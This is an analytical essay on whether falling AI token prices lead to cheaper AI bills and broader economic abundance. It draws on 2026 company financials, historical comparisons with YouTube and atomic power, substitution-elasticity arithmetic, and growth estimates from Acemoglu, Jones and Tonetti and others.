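A user's bill is the unit price times the amount used. If the price falls to a seventh of its old level and use grows tenfold, the bill rises by 43 per cent (10 × 1/7 ≈ 1.43). With that price cut, the bill falls only if use grows less than sevenfold.

The tests themselves followed a similar pattern. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running new models on the same questions stayed flat or rose, because the newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length. The software test cost thousands of dollars to run on some models.

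Customers could save money by staying with last year's level of ability, but they generally buy the new models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in 17 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company estimates in its filing that price cuts and discounts since the previous quarter reduced its revenue by about 600 million dollars, a little over 3 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned. A fivefold annual fall in prices would have cut them by a third in those three months. The two figures measure different things, since customers were also getting better models for their money and some may have switched to cheaper ones. But anyone who budgets for AI by extrapolating the price of a fixed level of ability will badly underestimate their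 spending.

Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* mentions that some organisations have already pulled back because of the cost of usage. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* says customers are deploying more agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and that each task takes more tokens than before. By April, more than a thousand customers were each spending at a rate of over $1 million a year.

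People who choose to spend more presumably get more, so a bigger bill isn't bad in itself. But heavy use gives companies a reason to keep the meter, because a flat fee loses money on the heaviest users, and the gap between light and heavy users becomes enormous once some of them leave agents running all day. Anthropic already earns most of its revenue from tokens used and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), and Morningstar's analyst expects the subscriptions to disappear. AI companies are relying more on the meter as their prices fall, though Strauss expected falling prices to do away with it.

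### The argument over YouTube

Chris Anderson and Malcolm Gladwell had much the same argument about video in 2009. In *Free*, Anderson argued that competition pushes a price down to the cost of supplying one more unit, which online is close to zero. One of his favourite examples was YouTube, where sending a video cost so little that the site could accept everything and charge nobody. Gladwell replied in his review of the book that a tiny cost multiplied by billions of views is large. Bandwidth alone would cost YouTube around 360 million dollars that year. Advertisers also didn't want to appear next to most of the videos, so the site had to pay for professional programmes as well. Gladwell cited a Credit Suisse estimate that YouTube would lose nearly half a billion dollars.

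Anderson was asked about the review at a talk in San Francisco. He replied that Gladwell had underestimated Google's economies of scale, that Gladwell's figures were off by a factor of ten, and that advertising always lags the audience. Batista, who heard the answer, called it "not-quite-compelling" in *Chris Anderson on "Free" at Global Business Network* (2009). Outsiders could only estimate the loss. *Guessing game* (Liedtke, 2009) reported a rival estimate of 174 million dollars, against Credit Suisse's 471 million. If the lower estimate was right, Gladwell's figure was off by a factor of almost three rather than the ten Anderson claimed.

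Costs were already falling. Data Center Knowledge's *YouTube's Bandwidth* (2009) describes how Google was carrying more of the traffic on its own network and exchanging traffic directly with other networks. Advanced Television's *YouTube $300m on bandwidth* (2009) reports that by September Credit Suisse estimated YouTube's bandwidth bill at about 300 million dollars, still more than the 240 million it expected in revenue, but now expected YouTube to become profitable.

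Anderson turned out to be right about the business. Google's chief executive announced that YouTube's revenue passed 60 billion dollars in 2025 (Pichai, in *Q4 earnings call*), about 250 times what Credit Suisse had expected for 2009. Google's parent company doesn't publish YouTube's profit separately, but it is hard to believe that it would have kept expanding the service for sixteen years while losing heavily on it. Gladwell was right that free video is expensive to provide in bulk. Advertisers and subscribers cover that cost, and nobody pays by the minute, so online video did become too cheap to meter in the strict sense.

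AI companies will find this harder to copy. Once a video is on a server, each extra view costs about the same small amount. An AI model has to compute a new response to every request, and a long task can take thousands of times as many tokens as a simple question. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026 and by August was on track to earn 1 billion dollars a year from them. Its total revenue in the third quarter alone was about 10 billion dollars, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026).

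### Do the prices cover the costs?

Low prices don't prove low costs, as buyers of turnkey reactors discovered when their next reactors cost more. If investors are paying part of every AI customer's bill, AI's falling prices partly reflect that subsidy.

OpenAI's accounts for the first quarter of 2026 help to settle this. Long (2026), in a Chinese report titled *Cash burn and revenue both triple*, gives revenue of 5.7 billion dollars and a cost of revenue, mainly for running the models, of 3.5 billion, for a gross margin of 39 per cent, up from 33 per cent a year earlier. Customers therefore paid more than it cost to serve them, but not enough to cover the further 8.6 billion spent on research and development, including work on the next generation of models. To cover both, OpenAI would have had to charge about 2.1 times as much without losing any business.

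Prices that fall 5- to 10-fold a year would make up for a 2.1-fold price increase in four to six months, so a subsidy of that size can't account for much of a decline that has gone on for years. The prices of open-weight models also suggest that the decline is mostly real. The companies that host them have no research to pay for and little room for profit, and Gundlach and colleagues found that these models' prices fell only slightly more slowly than the rest.

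The losses are still very large. The commentator Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 and reports a loss of about 38.5 billion dollars for that year in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). The adjusted operating loss rose from 10.1 billion dollars in the second quarter of 2026 to 10.9 billion in the third. Revenue grew by about half over the same period, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from roughly 1.50 dollars to 1.10.

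Anthropic comes much closer to covering its costs. It made its first operating profit, 974 million dollars, in the second quarter of 2026, then an operating loss of 567 million in the third. Nolan notes that the loss includes 2 billion dollars of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. But the underlying margin also shrank, from 19 to 15 per cent, mainly because Anthropic had bought 5 billion dollars' worth of computing at short notice (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Going by figures from Sacra, a company that researches private firms, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure, including both training new models and serving customers, up from 48 cents the quarter before.

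Anthropic's filing states that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts. One would expect short-term computing to be cheaper in a glut, so hardware was apparently scarce in 2026. Anthropic paid more for it even as the price of AI that reached any given test score kept falling.

To avoid paying such premiums, the companies are signing very long contracts. Anthropic has committed to spending 895 billion dollars, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and OpenAI had committed 665 billion by the end of 2025. Their customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Williams (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the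 spending.

### Chips and reactors

Most of the money spent on a data centre, as on a reactor, goes into building it. Suppose, in round numbers, that a data centre drawing a gigawatt, about the output of a large reactor, costs 40 billion dollars, with 25 billion for chips and other equipment that last five years and 15 billion for a building and electrical plant that last twenty. Spread evenly over those lifetimes and leaving out interest, that comes to 5.75 billion a year. Drawing a gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which at 6 cents each cost about 0.53 billion. On these assumptions, electricity is about 8 per cent of the combined annual cost.

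Free electricity would therefore make AI only about 8 per cent cheaper, a smaller saving than free coal would have given households in the 1950s. The cost of intelligence could fall close to the cost of electricity, as Altman expects, only if chips became almost free.

Chips have a much better chance of getting cheaper than reactors did. Manufacturers make them in huge numbers and bring out a new generation every year or two, while many American utilities built only one reactor. A data centre's owner can also replace outdated chips within a few years, whereas a reactor locks its owner into one technology for decades. But having to replace chips means that a data centre needs most of its investment again every five years or so, while a reactor can produce cheap power for a long time once it is paid off.

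### What would slow the fall

The price of an old ability eventually falls more slowly. Once a very small model can do the job, shrinking it further saves little, so the price falls only as fast as hardware and energy efficiency improve. The 1.7-fold rate of decline in the lowest band of scores seems to reflect this. Fast overall declines therefore depend on a supply of new abilities that start out expensive.

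Price cuts driven by competition also run out, because a company can give up its profit margin only once. Du dates the start of serious price competition to May 2024, when DeepSeek offered a model at 14 cents per million tokens, and finds that OpenAI's share of the market fell from 65 to 34 per cent in three years. Du's index of quality per dollar quadrupled during 2024 but rose only 3.5 per cent the following year. The index probably exaggerates the slowdown, because quality is scored out of 100 and scores near the top have little room to rise.

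The greater danger is to the research budget. OpenAI's customers don't yet pay for the work that produces better algorithms, so that work depends on investors. If investors stopped funding it, prices would rise only modestly at first, but the software gains of about threefold a year would become harder to sustain.

If demand fell short, prices might at first drop faster than ever, for a year or two, because the companies would owe the money for their computing anyway and would rather sell it cheaply than leave it idle. The decline would slow later, when nobody wanted to finance the next round of chips.

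## Whether cheap AI would make other things cheap

Falling AI prices support only half of the promise of AI abundance. The other half is that cheap AI will make houses, food, medical care and most other things cheap too, and token prices can't show whether it will. A company that gets its AI for nothing still has to pay for everything else it uses, just as a utility with free coal would still have to pay for its wires.

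### What one cheap input does to a price

The earlier calculations about free coal assumed that a producer keeps using its inputs in the same proportions. But companies use more of whatever gets cheaper, if they can. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another when their relative prices change. When σ is 0, the inputs can't replace each other. For example, a car needs four wheels however cheap wheels become. When σ is 1, a company spends the same share of its budget on each input whatever happens to prices. When σ is above 1, an input takes up a larger share of the budget as it gets cheaper.

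Suppose an input has a cost share of *s*, and its price falls to a fraction *p* of its old level while other inputs cost the same as before. If competition forces companies to pass on the saving, the product's price falls to this fraction of its old level:

P = [s·p^(1−σ) + (1−s)]^(1/(1−σ))

When σ is exactly 1 the exponent would require dividing by zero, but the formula approaches p^s, which is the right answer for that case. Take an input that makes up a fifth of a product's cost and becomes a hundred times cheaper, so that *s* is 0.2 and *p* is 0.01:

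| σ | Product's price, as a fraction of its old level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 |

The same fall in the price of AI could therefore make a product 20 or 95 per cent cheaper, depending on how much of the other inputs AI can replace.

If σ is below 1, further cuts in the input's price soon have little effect on the product's price. At σ = 0.5, a second hundredfold cut would lower the product's price only from 0.67 to 0.64, and making the input free would save almost nothing more. AI at a fixed level of ability has been getting several times cheaper each year, so most of the fall in such a product's price would come within a few years. After that, its price would depend on the other inputs.

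### Economists asked this about the atom first

Economists began studying the effects of cheap atomic power years before Strauss's speech. *Economic Aspects of Atomic Energy as a Source of Power* (1947), an article in the American Economic Review, examined how much atomic energy would cost compared with other sources and how its use would affect the economy.

The first comprehensive study, *Economic Aspects of Atomic Power* (Marschak and Schurr, 1950), came from the Cowles Commission, a group of economists at the University of Chicago. It examined the economy one industry at a time, including aluminium, steel, glass, cement, bricks, fertiliser, railways and home heating. This was sensible because electricity makes up perhaps a third of the cost of smelting aluminium but very little of the cost of a haircut. *Atomic Power in Selected Industries* (1949), a summary of the work published in the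 Harvard Business Review, noted that the cost of capital was a significant part of the cost of atomic power, but the cost of uranium or thorium was not.

Jacob Marschak brought in Herbert Simon, then a young political scientist, to help with the study, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Herbert A. Simon*. Simon, who later made the prediction about computer chess, wrote the chapters on what atomic power would do for national economies and for the industrialisation of poor countries.

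The book also considered the difficulty of getting heat to homes, which cost shares don't capture. A reactor is far too big to heat one house, so cheap atomic heat would have to be piped from a central plant. Tybout's 1957 paper for Congress, *Atomic Power and Energy Resource Planning*, cites the Cowles finding that piped heat would pay only in places with long, cold winters and about 10,000 people per square mile. Parts of Chicago, Milwaukee, Buffalo, Boston and the New York area qualified.

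Even if Strauss's forecast had come true, it would not have produced general abundance, as a rough estimate from the formula shows. Americans today spend around 500 billion dollars a year on electricity, a little under 2 per cent of GDP. With a cost share of 2 per cent and σ at 0.5, free electricity would make goods and services about 4 per cent cheaper on average. Even if σ were 1, a hundredfold fall in the price of electricity would make them only about 9 per cent cheaper.

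This calculation may be too pessimistic because it leaves out new products and new ways of making things. Tybout describes how factories had replaced steam engines, which drove machines through shafts and pulleys, with electric motors. By 1950 Americans used eight times as much electricity as in 1920. A cheap input can also lead to products that nobody had thought of when it was expensive, and a cost share measured beforehand doesn't include them. Cheap AI could do the same, though nobody can say in advance how much the new uses will be worth.

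### Why labour is different

The optimists have a good answer to the comparison with electricity, because AI can do work that companies now pay people to do, and companies spend far more on pay than on electricity. Wages and benefits are very roughly 60 per cent of national income in rich countries. If AI could do all of that work at a hundredth of the cost, prices would fall to 21 per cent of their old level if σ were 0.5, and to 6 per cent if σ were 1. Most people would call either result abundance.

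But the fall in prices depends heavily on how much of the work AI can do. If it could do only half, so that *s* were 0.3, prices would fall to 0.53 at a σ of 0.5. Making the AI another hundred times cheaper would lower them only to 0.49, whereas extending it to the other half of the work would more than halve them. Progress in what AI can do therefore matters much more for abundance than further cuts in its price.

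The formula also covers prices but not incomes. Someone who lost a job to the machine that made goods cheap may not be better off, even with lower prices.

AI could also make other inputs cheaper by helping people invent better ones. It might help design a better solar panel or a faster way of putting up houses, which cheap electricity could do little to achieve. Suppose AI did all the work at a hundredth of the cost and its research also halved the price of every other input. With σ at 0.5, prices would fall to 0.12 of their original level instead of 0.21. Benjamin Jones, an economist who studies innovation, discussed this effect in a San Francisco Fed webinar in April 2026 (*Benjamin F. Jones*, 2026) and thinks it may turn out to be AI's most important economic effect. He has also written that bottlenecks may limit the gains even if AI automates research.

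### Weak links

Charles Jones of Stanford has developed this worry about bottlenecks furthest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat all production as a set of tasks. A machine can completely replace a worker within any one task, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is well below 1, so doing more of one task hardly makes up for doing too little of another. An architect who can produce a million house plans a day doesn't increase the number of houses built if the bricklayers work at the same speed as before. Output can never exceed the output of the scarcest task, which they call a weak link.

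They went back over American data since 1950 to see how this had worked with earlier machines. At any given task, machines had improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people had. But most of the gain came from giving machines more tasks to do. If companies had kept on automating only the tasks that machines already did in 1950, and those machines had still improved at the rate they actually did, the country would have lost 87 per cent of its growth in total factor productivity by 2023. (Total factor productivity is output relative to all the labour and capital that go into it.)

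That finding fits the arithmetic above, but the data behind it are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks companies had automated in each year, and they call the measurement "heroic". They have better evidence that σ is low, citing 2025 work by the economist Alwyn Young that put the elasticity between capital and labour at around 0.4 to 0.5. But that estimate is based on machines that could do only some jobs, and AI may be able to do many more.

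Weak links may persist for different reasons. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) identifies physical work as the weak link. It defines a task as a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when either the amount of the task done or the value of doing a little more of it also grows without limit. If even one essential physical task cannot be automated, people will still have work to do however much computing there is. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last weak link will be checking. Even if AI does 99 per cent of the work, people have to verify the result, and that remaining 1 per cent holds back the explosion in growth that some economists' models predict.

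That 1 per cent is less of an obstacle to abundance than it sounds, because people whose old tasks are automated can move to the tasks that remain. Suppose σ is 0, the strictest case, and machines do half the work for free. Twice as many people can then do the other half, and output doubles. With 90 per cent automated, it rises tenfold, and with 99 per cent, a hundredfold. A hundredfold rise would be more than enough for abundance as most people understand the word, though it falls short of the infinite growth that the models are about. But the people who move must be able to do the remaining work. If the last task is surgery, a country can't move every former accountant into it, at least not quickly.

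By the same arithmetic, the gains could take a long time to appear. Going from no automation to 50 per cent only doubles output, while going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies it by ten. Jones therefore expects large gains only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. He still thinks AI "will likely be the most transformative technology of the modern era", as quoted in the Conversable Economist blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

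### Estimates for the whole economy

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate of what AI would add to American productivity over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that companies would profitably hand to AI, about 4.6 per cent, by the average saving on each, about 14 per cent. This is the cost-share formula with σ at 0, and it gives a gain of about 0.7 per cent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year that his inputs were too cautious, and put the gain at 0.7 percentage points a year.

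Acemoglu's method still seems reasonable for a first estimate, but his inputs now look much too low. They came from early experiments with chatbots, and AI can now carry out long tasks with little help. If companies gave AI 30 per cent of tasks and halved the cost of each, the same multiplication would give a gain of 15 per cent. That would be a very large effect for one technology, but still far from abundance.

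Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of automation across private business. In the other, the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has. In both, automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation, so growth accelerates. The blogger Bayesian Investor replies in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that even the faster scenario is too slow, because AI will take over tasks sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

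| Estimate | Effect of AI | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 points a year added to productivity growth | Under 1 per cent more output after ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points a year added | About 7 per cent more after ten years |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | Growth of 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 | Income doubles every 28 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pattern | Growth of 13 per cent a year by 2040, and an explosion around 2060 | Income doubles in under six years by 2040 |
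| Bayesian Investor | Growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040 | Income doubles in under three years by 2040 |

Jones and Tonetti mark their figures as preliminary, and the figures have changed a good deal, so it would be unwise to rely on any of their dates. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cited a forecast from a version available in early March that output would be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that an explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. A summary of an earlier webinar at Markus' Academy, a Princeton series, mentions a delay of 75 years. The version of 29 March brings the explosion forward to about 2060 in the extreme case.

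Coey thinks the two camps disagree mainly about how seriously to take weak links, and that seems right. Other models give the optimists some support. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI in research, describes one in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through the tasks fast enough. So the disagreement is largely about how fast automation will spread, particularly through physical work.

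### Evidence from 2026

More than a billion people now use AI, far more than used electricity from nuclear reactors in 1954. This shows that people find AI useful at its current price, which is zero for many of them, but it is little evidence of whether anything else has become cheaper. For example, someone who uses a chatbot to plan a kitchen still pays the same for the plumber.

The Remote Labor Index is better evidence because it measures whether AI can replace paid work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. They gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2. The share of this kind of work that AI can do has grown very fast, and that share matters more than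 the price of tokens.

But the index covers only projects that people do on a computer and send over the internet, so it leaves out building, nursing, cooking and driving. And if four in ten results are acceptable, the client still needs someone to identify them. If checking a project takes an expert a quarter as long as doing it, even free AI can't cut its cost by more than three quarters.

AI might make other inputs cheaper through research, but *AI in Science*, published by Codreanu and colleagues in September 2026, found signs of a bottleneck. It surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, nearly half of whom used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. AI was apparently helping them produce hypotheses faster than they could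 test them. These are the scientists' own estimates, and Google, which sells AI, took part in the study. The time saved also may not lead to discoveries. Still, nearly seven hours a week is substantial, and a growing backlog is what one would expect if AI sped up some stages of research but left laboratory work much as it was.

National productivity figures are still too noisy to show whether AI is having a modest effect. American output per hour fell by more than 1 per cent in 2022 and rose by more than 1 per cent in 2023, and AI can't have had much to do with either change. Swings of that size could obscure a gain of 0.7 points a year for several years, but not growth of 13 or 30 per cent a year. Todd noted in October that AI had not yet had a large effect on GDP. That rules out explosive growth having already begun, but it is little guide to whether such growth will happen in the 2030s.

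AI has made electricity more expensive. In the PJM grid, which serves about 67 million people in the eastern United States, utilities pay power stations in advance to be available when demand peaks. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26, and reached a cap of about $329 the following year. The grid's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the 2025–26 cost to data centres, including some that were planned but not yet built. That is about $140 for each person the grid serves, although businesses pay part of it.

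New data centres don't always raise bills. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, had tended to fall in the states where electricity use had grown fastest over the previous five years, because utilities could spread the cost of their wires over more sales. Prices jump when demand grows faster than companies can build power stations and lines, as happened in PJM. The shortage may well ease as construction catches up, but until then the data centres being built to make AI cheaper are raising households' electricity bills.
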